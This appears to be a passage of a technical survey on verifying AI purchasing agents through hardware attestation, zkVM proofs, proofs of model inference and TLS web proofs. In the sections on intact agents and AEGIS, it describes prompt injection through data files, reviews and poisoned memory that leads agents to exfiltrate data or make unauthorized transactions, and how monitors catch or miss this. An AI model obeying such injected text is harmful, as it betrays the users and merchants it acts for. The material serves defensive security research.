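The best available defense against physical attacks is to check where the machine is. In Sakurai's design, an organization that guards its computers, such as a cloud provider, signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the quote and then confirms that the processor's identifier matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from the contractor's own server would fail this second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the contractor's processor, which the organization has not certified. The extra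 check took about 5 milliseconds in tests.

Intel and AMD have comparable mechanisms, although AMD's is in principle only for cloud providers. Another approach uses a TPM, whose quote adds 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai. With any of these, the merchant could insist that the contractor run the agent in a large provider's data center. The contractor would then need help from inside that provider to attack the hardware. This requirement does not prevent attacks like Fabricked, in which the provider itself is the attacker.

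### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An attestation report can be genuine, fresh and about the right software, and still come from a different machine than the one the merchant is connected to. This problem arises when software combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Many systems send the attestation evidence during TLS's opening handshake, when the two sides agree on keys, so that the merchant can check it before any data flows.

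Suppose an attacker gets the merchant's software to connect to the attacker's server. That server passes the merchant's nonce to the genuine purchasing agent, gets genuine evidence back and forwards it. The merchant accepts the evidence and now has an encrypted connection to the attacker. If the evidence names a public key that the server must use, the attacker also needs the matching private key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) points out that the private key might leak, or might be predictable if the virtual machine generated it from poor random numbers.

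*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post by the confidential computing company Anjuna, explains that the machine produces its evidence before the key that will encrypt the application's data exists, so the evidence cannot refer to that key. The fault is in the protocol built on top of the processor's isolation, which remains intact.

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to examine seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection during the handshake. None tied the evidence to the application's traffic. The first vulnerability they reported received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and others published in August 2026 scored 9.1. The vendor Privasys abandoned the approach in September. Sardar and colleagues list the Edgeless Systems and Meta implementations as still vulnerable at that time.

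The fix is to attest after the handshake and include in the evidence a value derived from secrets that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the merchant and another to the agent, each with different secrets, so evidence made for one fails verification on the other. Sardar (2026) presented the relay with an AI agent as the impersonated party, and proposes building the fix on Exported Authenticators, an existing TLS mechanism for proving identity over an open connection. In a summary from the same week in March, Sardar (2026) listed known attacks on attestation before and during the handshake, but none on attestation afterward.

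*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that leaves existing applications unchanged. Its system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's one-time contribution to the session key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. It is designed to counter an attacker who reads everything while forwarding requests to the real service, so that the service appears to work normally.

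The purchasing agent's orders are less exposed, because the evidence covers the order itself through H(*m*). An attacker who relays the order can read it but cannot change it. The attacker may still be able to send it to the wrong party. Suppose the agent wants to buy from merchant X, which is dishonest. X starts a purchase with merchant Y, receives Y's nonce and gives it to the agent as its own. The agent returns an order, a signature and a quote covering that nonce, and X forwards them all to Y. Every check passes, and Y ships sixty laptops to a school that never dealt with it. To prevent this, the evidence has to name the recipient:

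*d* = H(*pk* ‖ *n* ‖ merchant's name ‖ H(*m*)).

Naming the merchant in the order also works, provided that Y checks the name.

### An intact agent with bad instructions

An agent that matches its record is still open to prompt injection, although attestation can reduce the opportunities for it. A program in a TEE can fetch price lists only from merchants' authenticated websites and attest that it did so, which would keep out a forged list. But a trusted site can still carry text from untrusted people, such as customer reviews, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes. An injection can also have a lasting effect if the agent saves what it read. The survey cites experiments on agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for managing cryptocurrency, in which small corruptions of an agent's memory led to unauthorized transactions.

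Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose attesting what an agent does instead of what code it runs. Their system, AEGIS, is for high-performance computing (HPC) clusters, the large shared computers that scientists use. An agent on a cluster usually has all its user's access rights, so an instruction hidden in a data file can make the agent read another project's data and send it out through its ordinary encrypted calls to a language model, even though the login and file permissions are valid.

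AEGIS gives each task a *constraint profile*, which lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and limits its data volume and running time. A person can write the profile, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS binds the signed profile to the agent's job on the cluster. A monitor in the operating system then records the agent's file access, network connections and program launches. Every second, the monitor sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier has the cluster slow the job down for a minor violation, or end the job and revoke its credentials for a critical one.

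The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, AEGIS raises an alert, because two hijacked agents could pass data between them while each looked harmless on its own.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each. AEGIS detected all of them in about half a second, with at most a few hundred bytes of data leaked. The half second mostly reflects the one-second reporting interval, since the researchers launched each attack midway through it. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. On recorded versions of the same attacks, network filtering, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four.

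Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against only four attacks, and it has a mechanism for each. When they switched off any one of four checks, such as the one for pairs of agents, only the matching attack got through. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 7% would also raise none about one time in twenty. The verifier used about 0.04% of a processor's time. Monitoring slowed file operations by 24–28% in a worst-case test and simulated mixed workloads by 1–4%.

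A monitor like this could complement hardware attestation for the purchasing agent. AEGIS assumes that whoever runs the computer is honest and that its kernel is intact. Those assumptions are reasonable for a university cluster but not for the contractor's server. The contractor could put the monitor and its rules inside the measured virtual machine, and the merchant could then check from the quote which rules were in force. Li and colleagues caution that the protection depends on the quality of the profile. An order for sixty laptops sent to a thief's address uses a permitted tool and a permitted merchant, so the monitor would miss it unless the profile also listed the school's delivery addresses.

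## Zero-knowledge proofs of an agent's program and model

Evidence from a TEE is only as trustworthy as the processor that produces it, and a contractor who keeps the server in its own office can attack the processor. The contractor can make a zero-knowledge proof on any computer, and the merchant can rely on it without trusting the contractor or a chipmaker, because faking one would require breaking the cryptography. However, proving that a program ran can take thousands of times as long as running it.

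### How a zkVM makes a proof

Lin and colleagues break a zkVM into five algorithms: setup, commitment, compilation, proving and verification. For the purchasing agent's program *P*, the process goes like this:

1. Setup produces public parameters and a verification key *vk*.
2. The contractor computes the program commitment *C*_P = CommitProg(*P*), and the registration record lists it.
3. The compiler turns each kind of machine instruction into equations called constraints. For an instruction that adds registers *a* and *b* and stores the result in *c*, the constraint is *c* − *a* − *b* = 0. Other constraints require each instruction to be the one that *P* has at that position.
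4. The zkVM runs *P* on public inputs *x*_pub, which the merchant will see, and private inputs, which it won't. It records the state of the machine after every instruction. This list, *s*_0, …, *s*_T, is the execution trace.
5. The prover computes a proof π that some trace satisfies all the constraints, starts from these public inputs and ends with the output *y*.
6. The merchant computes Verify(*vk*, *C*_P, *x*_pub, *y*, π), which accepts or rejects.

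The merchant can verify the proof without checking each constraint. In a common design, the prover turns each column of the trace into a polynomial and commits to it with hashes. A single wrong entry makes the polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking a modest number of random points exposes it. A hash of the commitments determines the points, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones.

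Suppose *P* contains the approval rule as ordinary code. If an order exceeds $20,000, the program stops unless the order has a staff member's valid digital signature. The signature is a private input and the order is the output. If a contractor deletes the rule, the program's commitment changes and its proofs fail against *C*_P, and if the contractor keeps *P* but alters the trace to skip the check, the trace violates a constraint. The merchant learns that a valid approval existed without learning who gave it.

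The private inputs are hidden only from the merchant. The contractor's machine has all of them in readable form, including the agent's private key, whereas a TEE would keep that key from the contractor.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes how the zkVM SP1 shrinks its proofs. SP1 first makes a proof of several megabytes, then uses a second proof system, Groth16, to prove that the first proof is valid. The final proof is about 1.5 KB with its public values, and checking it takes the same effort however long the program ran. Groth16 depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

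### BAID's chain of proofs

Lin and colleagues' BAID (Binding Agent ID) uses a zkVM to check an agent at the time of use. A smart contract on Ethereum stores the agent's identifier, which combines the program commitment, a hash of the agent's configuration file, the user's identifier and a name. The configuration file holds a template of the owner's face along with behavioral rules and security policies. BAID then makes proofs in three phases.

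Phase 1 checks who is operating the agent. A neural network reduces a camera image of the operator's face to 128 numbers, and a program in the zkVM compares them with the owner's stored template. The proof shows that their similarity meets a set threshold without revealing either.

Phase 2 checks the configuration. BAID fetches the registered hash from Ethereum with a Merkle proof, a short list of hashes that ties one entry to a fingerprint of the contract's whole storage. The zkVM program hashes the local configuration file and confirms that the result matches the registered hash and that the contract stores that hash.

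Phase 3 covers the agent's work one turn at a time. In each turn, the agent receives a query, sends a prompt to a remote language model, runs the tool that the reply calls for, and updates its state. The zkVM program uses a proof about the TLS connection to check which server the reply came from, and it checks that the agent's code handled the reply correctly. It also verifies the proof from the previous step, and this recursion keeps the turns in order. If each turn had a separate proof, a contractor could present the same turn twice or leave out the one in which the agent asked for payment approval.

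Lin and colleagues ran the sequence on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, using version 1.0 of the RISC Zero zkVM.

| Step | Running the program | Proving | Proof size | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: operator's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Phase 2: configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Phase 3: turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
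| Phase 3: turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Phase 3: turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The whole run took 73 milliseconds to execute and about 162 seconds to prove, roughly 2,200 times as long. The merchant needs to verify only the last proof, because it covers the others.

Lin and colleagues state in their appendix that the final proof has a constant size of 150–250 KB, but in their measurements it grew by about 249 KB at every step. The prototype seems to keep the earlier proofs instead of compressing them. At that rate, a 20-turn purchase would take about 14 minutes to prove and end with a proof of about 5.5 MB.

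These figures probably overstate the proving time and proof size BAID would need now. The M1 came out in 2020, and zkVMs have improved since. SP1's second stage would replace the 1,236 KB proof with one of about 1.5 KB, though it would require some extra proving. The contractor can also prove the earlier turns while the agent is still working, so on the M1 the merchant would wait about 40 seconds for the last turn, which is a short delay for a shipment of sixty laptops.

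### Whether the agent used the configuration

The Phase 2 proof establishes that H(Config_local) equals the registered hash, but Config_local is a private input supplied by the prover. The contractor can run the agent from a copy with the approval rule removed and give the zkVM the registered file. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the contractor has a file matching the hash.

The recursive proofs do not change this. Each turn's proof confirms that the Phase 2 proof is valid. But Lin and colleagues list only the query, the previous state, the model's reply and the tool's result as inputs for a turn, and leave out the configuration. Unless the agent's program checks the file, nothing links the file in Phase 2 to the rules that the agent follows in Phase 3.

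One fix is to make the configuration part of the agent's starting state. The program would load the file, hash it, publish the hash as an output, and use the same bytes for everything that follows. Because every later state builds on the starting state, a match between the published hash and the record would show the merchant that each turn started from the registered rules.

The face check has a similar weakness. Its formula requires only that two sufficiently similar vectors exist, and the prover supplies both. Lin and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker control the computer that runs the agent, so the attacker could skip the camera and enter the stored template twice. To prevent this, the proof would have to include something the camera signed.

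The language model also runs outside the proof. BAID's zkVM program receives the model's reply as data and shows that the agent's code acted on it correctly. The proof about the TLS connection identifies the server that sent the reply, but not the weights that produced it. If the school's rule exists only in the prompt, whether the agent follows it depends on the unproven model. A rule in the program's code is safer because the zkVM proof covers it whatever the model replies.

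### Binding a proof to the agent

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* objects that a proof about code need not concern the running agent. The objection holds for a proof that *P* always asks for approval above $20,000, because the contractor could prove that and run something else. BAID's proofs, by contrast, establish that the program with commitment *C*_P ran and produced a certain output. But the run could have happened last month, or on the machine of another customer who has the same program. Lin and colleagues list no challenge from the verifier among the inputs to the configuration proof, so a contractor could make that proof once and reuse it until the contract's storage changed.

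Adding a key and a fresh nonce answers most of this. The merchant sends a nonce *n*. The contractor runs *P* in the zkVM with *n* and the merchant's name as public inputs and the agent's private key *sk* as a private input. The program computes the public key *pk* from *sk*, draws up the order *m*, and outputs

*y* = (*pk* ‖ merchant's name ‖ *n* ‖ H(*m*)).

The merchant verifies the proof against *C*_P and checks that *pk* is the key in the registration record. A valid proof then shows that the registered program produced this order, for this merchant, after the merchant chose the nonce, and that whoever supplied the inputs had the registered key. The nonce must stay valid for longer than it takes to generate the proof. The 60 seconds that Zou and colleagues allow in InterSAGE would be tight for BAID on an M1.

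Suzuki's system includes the key in two practical ways. At registration, a zkVM program derives the public key from the private one, as above. For each later step, the agent signs the result outside the proof, because the blockchain can check a signature with much less computation than the zkVM would need.

With a proof like this, it doesn't matter where the program runs. Under hardware attestation, the merchant has to rule out the possibility that an intact copy supplies good evidence while an altered copy signs the orders. Here the altered copy cannot get its order into the output of a run of *P*. But the contractor can read *sk* and sign anything with it, so the merchant has to require a proof with every order and give no weight to a signature alone.

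Two weaknesses remain because the contractor chooses what goes into the zkVM. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so the contractor can run the agent repeatedly and prove only the run whose order it likes. The contractor can also go back to an earlier state. BAID's recursion proves that each turn follows from the one before, but two different turns can follow from the same state, each with a valid proof. A rollback that restores the agent's yearly budget therefore works here too.

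An intruder on the contractor's server can also read the key and the configuration file, run the genuine program with instructions to ship the laptops elsewhere, and get a valid proof. Only rules inside *P* can stop this. For example, if *P* requires a staff signature that covers the delivery address, the intruder needs the staff member's key as well.

The contractor's unrecorded repair fails here, as it does under attestation, because the repaired program has a new commitment. The owner would have to update the record on Ethereum. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an update cost about a quarter as much as registering an agent.

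### Proving the model's own arithmetic

None of these proofs would detect the cheaper model. To do that, a proof has to cover the calculation that turns the prompt into a reply. In general, the prover publishes commitments to the weights, Com(θ), and to the input, Com(*x*), along with the reply *y* and a proof that *y* = *f*_θ(*x*), where *f*_θ is the model with weights θ. The registration record would list Com(θ) as the reference value.

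Running a large language model inside a general zkVM would be extremely slow, because the zkVM proves each instruction separately and a single reply takes trillions of them. Researchers instead design proof systems for the operations that models use.

The first step is to commit to the model. For a model with public weights, the commitment can be the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash that covers the whole file and that anyone can recompute from a download. Other kinds of commitment take longer to make. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, needs 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The commitment normally has to be made only once, because later proofs can refer to it.

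#### Making the model exact

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, and the computer rounds the result of each operation. The order of operations affects the rounding, so the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even in a different batch of requests. A proof needs a function with one right answer and works with whole numbers modulo a large prime.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding step. The function also includes choosing the words of the reply. If the model picks words at random, the randomness comes from a seed that depends on a number from the client, so the server's operator cannot keep drawing until they get a reply they prefer.

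Solberg uses the prime *p* = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on a graphics processor. But *p* + 5 equals 5 in arithmetic modulo *p*, so if a sum inside the model could exceed *p*, a dishonest prover could change the true result by a multiple of *p* without violating any constraint. Sums of 8-bit products in these models can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of *p*, which leaves little margin. Solberg's system adds bounds that keep both sides of every constraint below *p*.

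The integer version does not exactly match the original model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B (a model with 32 billion parameters) ranked the same next token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg also found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

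The server has to run the integer version for its customers too, or the proof will cover a different model from the one they use. For the purchasing agent, the school should therefore run its month of tests on the integer version, and the record should hold that version's commitment.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the floating-point model unchanged and proves that each operation's result falls within an allowed rounding range. In calibration tests on five models, this approach never rejected an honest result in more than 1.8 million blocks of matrix multiplications. Proving is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of Solberg's.

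#### Why softmax is expensive

Most of the work of running a model is matrix multiplication, which is easy to prove because checking a product takes far less computation than computing it. The nonlinear steps in between are a small share of that work but a large share of the proof. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into proportions that add up to one, and exponentials have no short equation over whole numbers. Proof systems usually handle them by proving that each pair of input and output appears in a table of precomputed results.

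*zkLLMPoT* breaks down the proving time for models with a little over a billion parameters and a 512-token input. Softmax took 56–64% of the time. All the ordinary matrix layers together took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, and the elementwise nonlinear functions, which act on one number at a time, took 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.

Softmax takes so long to prove because of attention, which compares each token with all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. In Solberg's tests, one text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds to prove, while four texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in total. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) also found that length affects proving time much more than the precision of the weights does. Going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the proving time for two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 1.8 times. This is a problem for agents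 because they tend to work with long inputs. The purchasing agent, for example, might read dozens of price lists before it orders anything.

Splitting the proof into pieces keeps each proof small, but proving time can still grow with the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, with proofs of 3.2–3.7 KB regardless of the layer's width. As the tested models grew, proving time stayed at about 6.3 seconds for the ordinary layers but kept rising for attention.

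### How long a proof takes

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from Llama-2-7B. It also cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through Llama-2-13B, after 986 seconds of commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter version and measured 388 seconds.

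The fastest systems of 2026 handle far larger models. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system unrelated to the Llama model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

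| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General compiler | Llama-2-7B | One token | 2,646 s | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | Merbaum and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, prompt and reply | 92.5 s | Solberg |
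| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | Solberg |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table shows a trend and not a ranking.

In Solberg's measurements on the same graphics processor, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B reads a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds and then writes 27.5 tokens per second, so a user waits about 20 seconds for a 512-token reply. Proving that exchange would take roughly 105 seconds, about five times as long. The gap in processor time is much wider, because a server handles many requests together. With 32 at once, each uses about 2.4 seconds of processor time, so the proof takes more than 40 times as much as the reply, which agrees with Solberg's own figure of 41 to 50 times.

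At public rental prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the purchasing agent called its model 30 times before placing the order, proving every call would cost about $1.90 and take one graphics processor about 46 minutes. The merchant could wait for the proof before shipping. This seems affordable for a $48,000 order but would be excessive for a restaurant booking.

The two leading systems also differ in ways that matter for agents. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, so a company could use it for a private model. The proofs take up about 19 MB per request. By default, each proof covers a single token, and only if the model always picks the most likely token. A looser optional mode checks every token of a stored reply. According to Solberg, a reply that the server cut short would still pass. An agent's reply could therefore lose a final sentence that asks for approval.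 FlashProve can prove 24 requests together, which by Solberg's figures cuts the time to about nine seconds per request.

Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point at which the model stops. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the calculation, and roughly 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Revealing the weights is harmless if they are already public, but the proofs also expose information about the prompt. Solberg intends them for auditors, who could check a contractor's orders after the fact.

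### Cheaper checks on a model

Some methods avoid most of the proving cost by asking more of the party that checks, or by promising less.

In Merbaum and colleagues' system, the server performs the model's matrix multiplications and sends the results to the client, which performs the nonlinear steps itself. Those steps take little compute to run but a lot to prove. The client could check a product *y* = *Mx* by picking a random vector *r* and comparing (*r*ᵀ*M*)*x* with *r*ᵀ*y*, and a wrong *y* would almost always fail. But computing *r*ᵀ*M* takes as much work as the multiplication, so the system prepares an encoded copy of *M* once, and the client combines only a few rows of that copy for each check.

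The server does almost no extra work. A laptop without a graphics card generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second with Llama 4 Maverick, a model it could not have run on its own. The method requires public weights, and the client has to follow the whole calculation. This arrangement would suit a contractor who rents computing power from a company they don't trust. To use the method, a merchant would have to redo the nonlinear part of everything the agent's model computed, and would see the school's prompts in the process.

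*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses a statistical check. The prover commits to all the calculation's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, and the prover reveals the values and weights along it. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but the data grows from 183 KB to about 3.4 MB.

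*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains why such a small sample can work. Two models that behave differently also have different values throughout their layers, so checking almost any path is likely to reveal a substitute. The guarantee covers a provider who runs another model and reports its values honestly, but the survey lists catching a provider who invents the values as an open problem. The method would therefore probably catch a contractor who switched to the smaller model to save on fees and otherwise followed the protocol, but one willing to write special software might get past it.

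### Weights derived from the agent's key

All of these methods treat the key and the weights as separate things that a record has to tie together. Suzuki's design makes one from the other. The agent's weights are

*W* = HKDF(*sk*),

where HKDF is a standard function that stretches one secret into as many random-looking bytes as needed. Anyone who holds the private key can regenerate the weights, and no other weights belong to that key.

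At registration, the agent's owner proves in the SP1 zkVM that the public key and the hash of the weights both come from the same private key. A smart contract on the Solana blockchain stores the public key, the hash of the weights and a commitment to the agent's starting state. For every later step, the agent submits a proof that

- the weights it used have the hash H(*W*),
- its previous state matches the commitment *c*_{t−1},
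- one step of the network from that state, with those weights, gives a new state with commitment *c*_t.

The contract accepts the step only after it verifies the proof, confirms that H(*W*) and *c*_{t−1} match its stored values, and checks the agent's signature on *c*_t. When Suzuki tried to substitute other weights, the contract rejected them.

The agent ran for 2.36 days on Solana's public test network. Its host had to resume it twice, and the contract rejected none of its steps. Each step carries a proof of about 1.5 KB and at least two signatures. Solana's base fee for two signatures is 0.00001 SOL, a small fraction of a cent. The agent's host also pays to create the proofs.

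Suzuki's network has 416 weights, stored in 1,664 bytes. At each step it takes in five numbers and puts out five, and it has a memory of 16 numbers. Qwen2.5-32B has about 77 million times as many weights. The main obstacle to using the design for a language model, more than size, is that the main design uses random weights generated from a key and never trains them. A language model gets its abilities from training, so its weights cannot be generated this way.

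The proofs for the individual steps do not depend on this derivation. They show only that the weights have the registered hash, which would work equally well for trained weights if a registry listed their hash next to the agent's public key. The private key also remains on a single host, so an intruder there could take both the key and the weights.

The stored state is the part the purchasing agent could use most directly. If two steps start from the same state, the contract accepts the one that arrives first and rejects the other. If a contractor rolled the agent back to recover the $48,000 it had spent, the contract would reject the step for the second order because its stored state would already have changed. This protection would require the agent to post each step to a blockchain and the merchant to check there before shipping.

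## Evidence about models reached over an API

Many agents send each prompt to a model on another company's servers through an API, a web interface for programs, and act on the text that comes back. If the purchasing agent works this way, a quote from a TEE or a proof from a zkVM can show that the registered program is running, but neither covers the machine running the model that reads the school's request and decides what to buy.

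### What the contractor and the provider can each falsify

The contractor's program writes every request and is the first to read every reply, so the contractor can change the prompt before sending it, ask for a smaller model or raise the temperature. The contractor can also change "sixteen" to "sixty" in a reply, discard the reply and ask again, or invent one without contacting the model company. It can also claim to have used a model that it never called.

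The model company, or *provider*, controls everything behind the API. It can run a smaller model under the registered name, add instructions to the prompt that no customer sees, or make up the results of tools that it hosts. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that these steps stay hidden even when the agent's program runs on the user's own device. An accurate record of the traffic between contractor and provider would expose a changed prompt or an invented reply, but not a smaller model on the provider's side, because the messages would carry the same model name either way.

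Sometimes a third company stands between the two. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money. Such a service can alter both requests and replies, so even the contractor may not know which model answered.

### An identity document with a verifier for each part

*VET Your Agent* treats the host as the main adversary and the provider as honest. Its framework, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), describes an agent as a model plus a set of tools. An Agent Identity Document (AID) lists each of these parts with two kinds of data:

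AID = ((model, *V*_model), (tool 1, *V*_1), (tool 2, *V*_2), …)

The first item in each pair describes the part, for instance by name and network address. The second, *V*, holds whatever an outsider needs to check that part's outputs. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document:

ID = H(serialize(AID)).

The hash covers the checks as well as the parts, so if the contractor replaces a strict witness with one who will sign anything, the agent's identifier changes.

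For a remote model, VET's document contains the hashes of two small functions. One turns the conversation so far into a web request, and the other extracts the answer and any tool calls from the reply. The contractor sends the merchant a trace, which is the ordered list of requests and replies with a proof for each. The merchant checks every proof and confirms that each request follows from what came before it. VET does not measure the agent's program, so the contractor could run a different one, but the merchant accepts its output only if the registered agent could have produced the same trace.

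The sample document in *VET Your Agent* has no separate field for a system prompt, so the check would cover the school's approval rule only if the rule were part of the request function.

VET considers three established ways to prove what a remote model did. Succinct cryptographic proofs require, by its estimate, 100 to 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself, while TEEs require at most about 1.3 times. In re-execution, several parties repeat the computation and compare results, so the resources needed grow with the number of parties. In a less demanding "optimistic" version, one party does the computation and the others repeat it only if someone disputes the result.

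None of these suits an ordinary API. The first two require the provider to change its servers. Re-execution requires outputs that repeat exactly, and only the provider of a closed model has the weights needed to rerun it. Solberg has proved replies from a model with 32 billion parameters, so the researchers' view that cryptographic proofs suit only models about the size of GPT-2 is out of date. However, a provider would still have to produce the proofs.

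### How a web proof shows which server replied

A TLS connection does not by itself give the client evidence it can show to others, because the client and the server share the secret keys used to compute a tag for each message. The client can rely on the tag because it knows it did not write the message, but nobody else can, since the client could have computed the tag itself. A client that ran a session with no third party involved can therefore produce any transcript it likes, and TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot.

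A *web proof*, also called zkTLS, adds a witness to the session while it happens. TLSNotary is an open-source project that makes these proofs, and VET uses its software. For the purchasing agent, the steps are:

1. The contractor's host opens a connection to the provider, and a witness called the *notary* takes part in the handshake. The two use multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. Each ends up with a share of the session keys, and neither has a whole key.
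2. The host writes the request. Host and notary encrypt it together, and the host sends it. The provider sees an ordinary connection.
3. The encrypted reply arrives. The host cannot forge one, because it lacks the full key. The two decrypt the reply together in such a way that only the host sees the text.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them.
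5. The host gives the merchant the signed commitment and the parts of the transcript that the merchant needs. It can blank out the rest, such as the password for its account with the provider.
6. The merchant checks the notary's signature, the provider's certificate and the match between the revealed text and the commitment. It then confirms that the registered function built the request and that the order is the one in the reply.

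The witness has to be present during the session, because no later calculation can replace it. Lin and colleagues check the TLS session inside a zkVM, but the steps they list include no witness. If the contractor's machine holds the session key, it could presumably encrypt an invented reply with a valid tag and prove that the session was in order.

A web proof can show what a provider's server sent, but not which model produced it. If the reply contains a field that names the model, the proof shows that the server sent that field, but the provider can put any name in it. The provider generates the text before TLS encrypts it, and the notary's share of a key has no connection to the model's weights. VET's security argument therefore assumes that each outside service behaves as its interface specifies.

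The proof also identifies only the server at the other end of the connection. VET's tests used GPT-4o through an endpoint run by the company RedPill. A web proof for that call would establish what RedPill sent, but the merchant would have to trust RedPill's claim that OpenAI's model wrote it.

### What the notary has to be trusted for

The notary sees only encrypted data, so the contractor doesn't expose its prompts by using a notary. The merchant needs the notary to be honest, because the host and notary together hold all the shares of the keys and could collude to fabricate a conversation with the provider.

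A merchant can avoid this by acting as the notary. TLSNotary recommends this when only one party needs to be convinced and that party can be online during the session. But the purchasing agent calls its model many times while comparing price lists, before it has chosen a merchant, and the merchant cannot join those sessions after they end.

The other options reduce the risk without removing it. The merchant can require signatures from several independent notaries, so the contractor would have to corrupt that many. *VET Your Agent* also suggests splitting one notary's work among several organizations, which TLSNotary did not consider practical as of June 2026. The notary can already run inside a TEE, which raised the total time for a 32-call session from 136 to 152 seconds in VET's tests.

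These proofs also depend on the notary staying in operation. Some of VET's tests used a free public notary server that has shut down, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. Because the identity document contains the notary's public key, an agent that relied on that notary would need a new document and therefore a new identifier. The technology is also unfinished. Work on TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, is on hold, according to PSE's *TLSNotary*, a status page from the group behind the project. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, it would unintentionally make these proofs impossible for its API.

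### Proxies

In TLSNotary's faster proxy mode, the host connects through the witness, which forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Afterward, the host proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind the handshake the witness saw, and the witness uses the result to check the tags on the server's messages. The contractor could still defeat this check by diverting the witness's connection to a fake server, so TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) recommends the joint method when the stakes are high.

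A *TEE proxy* is a small program inside a TEE that passes requests to the provider and signs a record of what went through. It needs no joint computation, but it handles the traffic in readable form. Anyone who breaks into the TEE could read the contractor's prompts and account password, and someone who extracted the signing key could also forge the record. *VET Your Agent* recommends TEE proxies for public data such as prices, and web proofs for secrets.

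If the purchasing agent already runs under dstack, its own program can do the proxy's job. The measured program checks the provider's certificate, and the contractor cannot read or alter the connection from outside, so the merchant can learn from the agent's evidence which server replied. This requires the provider's address and the model's name to be in the container image, because dstack does not measure the values of environment variables.

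### How much delay the proofs add

VET timed five models with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB reply. It measured web proofs at the start of a conversation and again on the 32nd call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first call | Web proof, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
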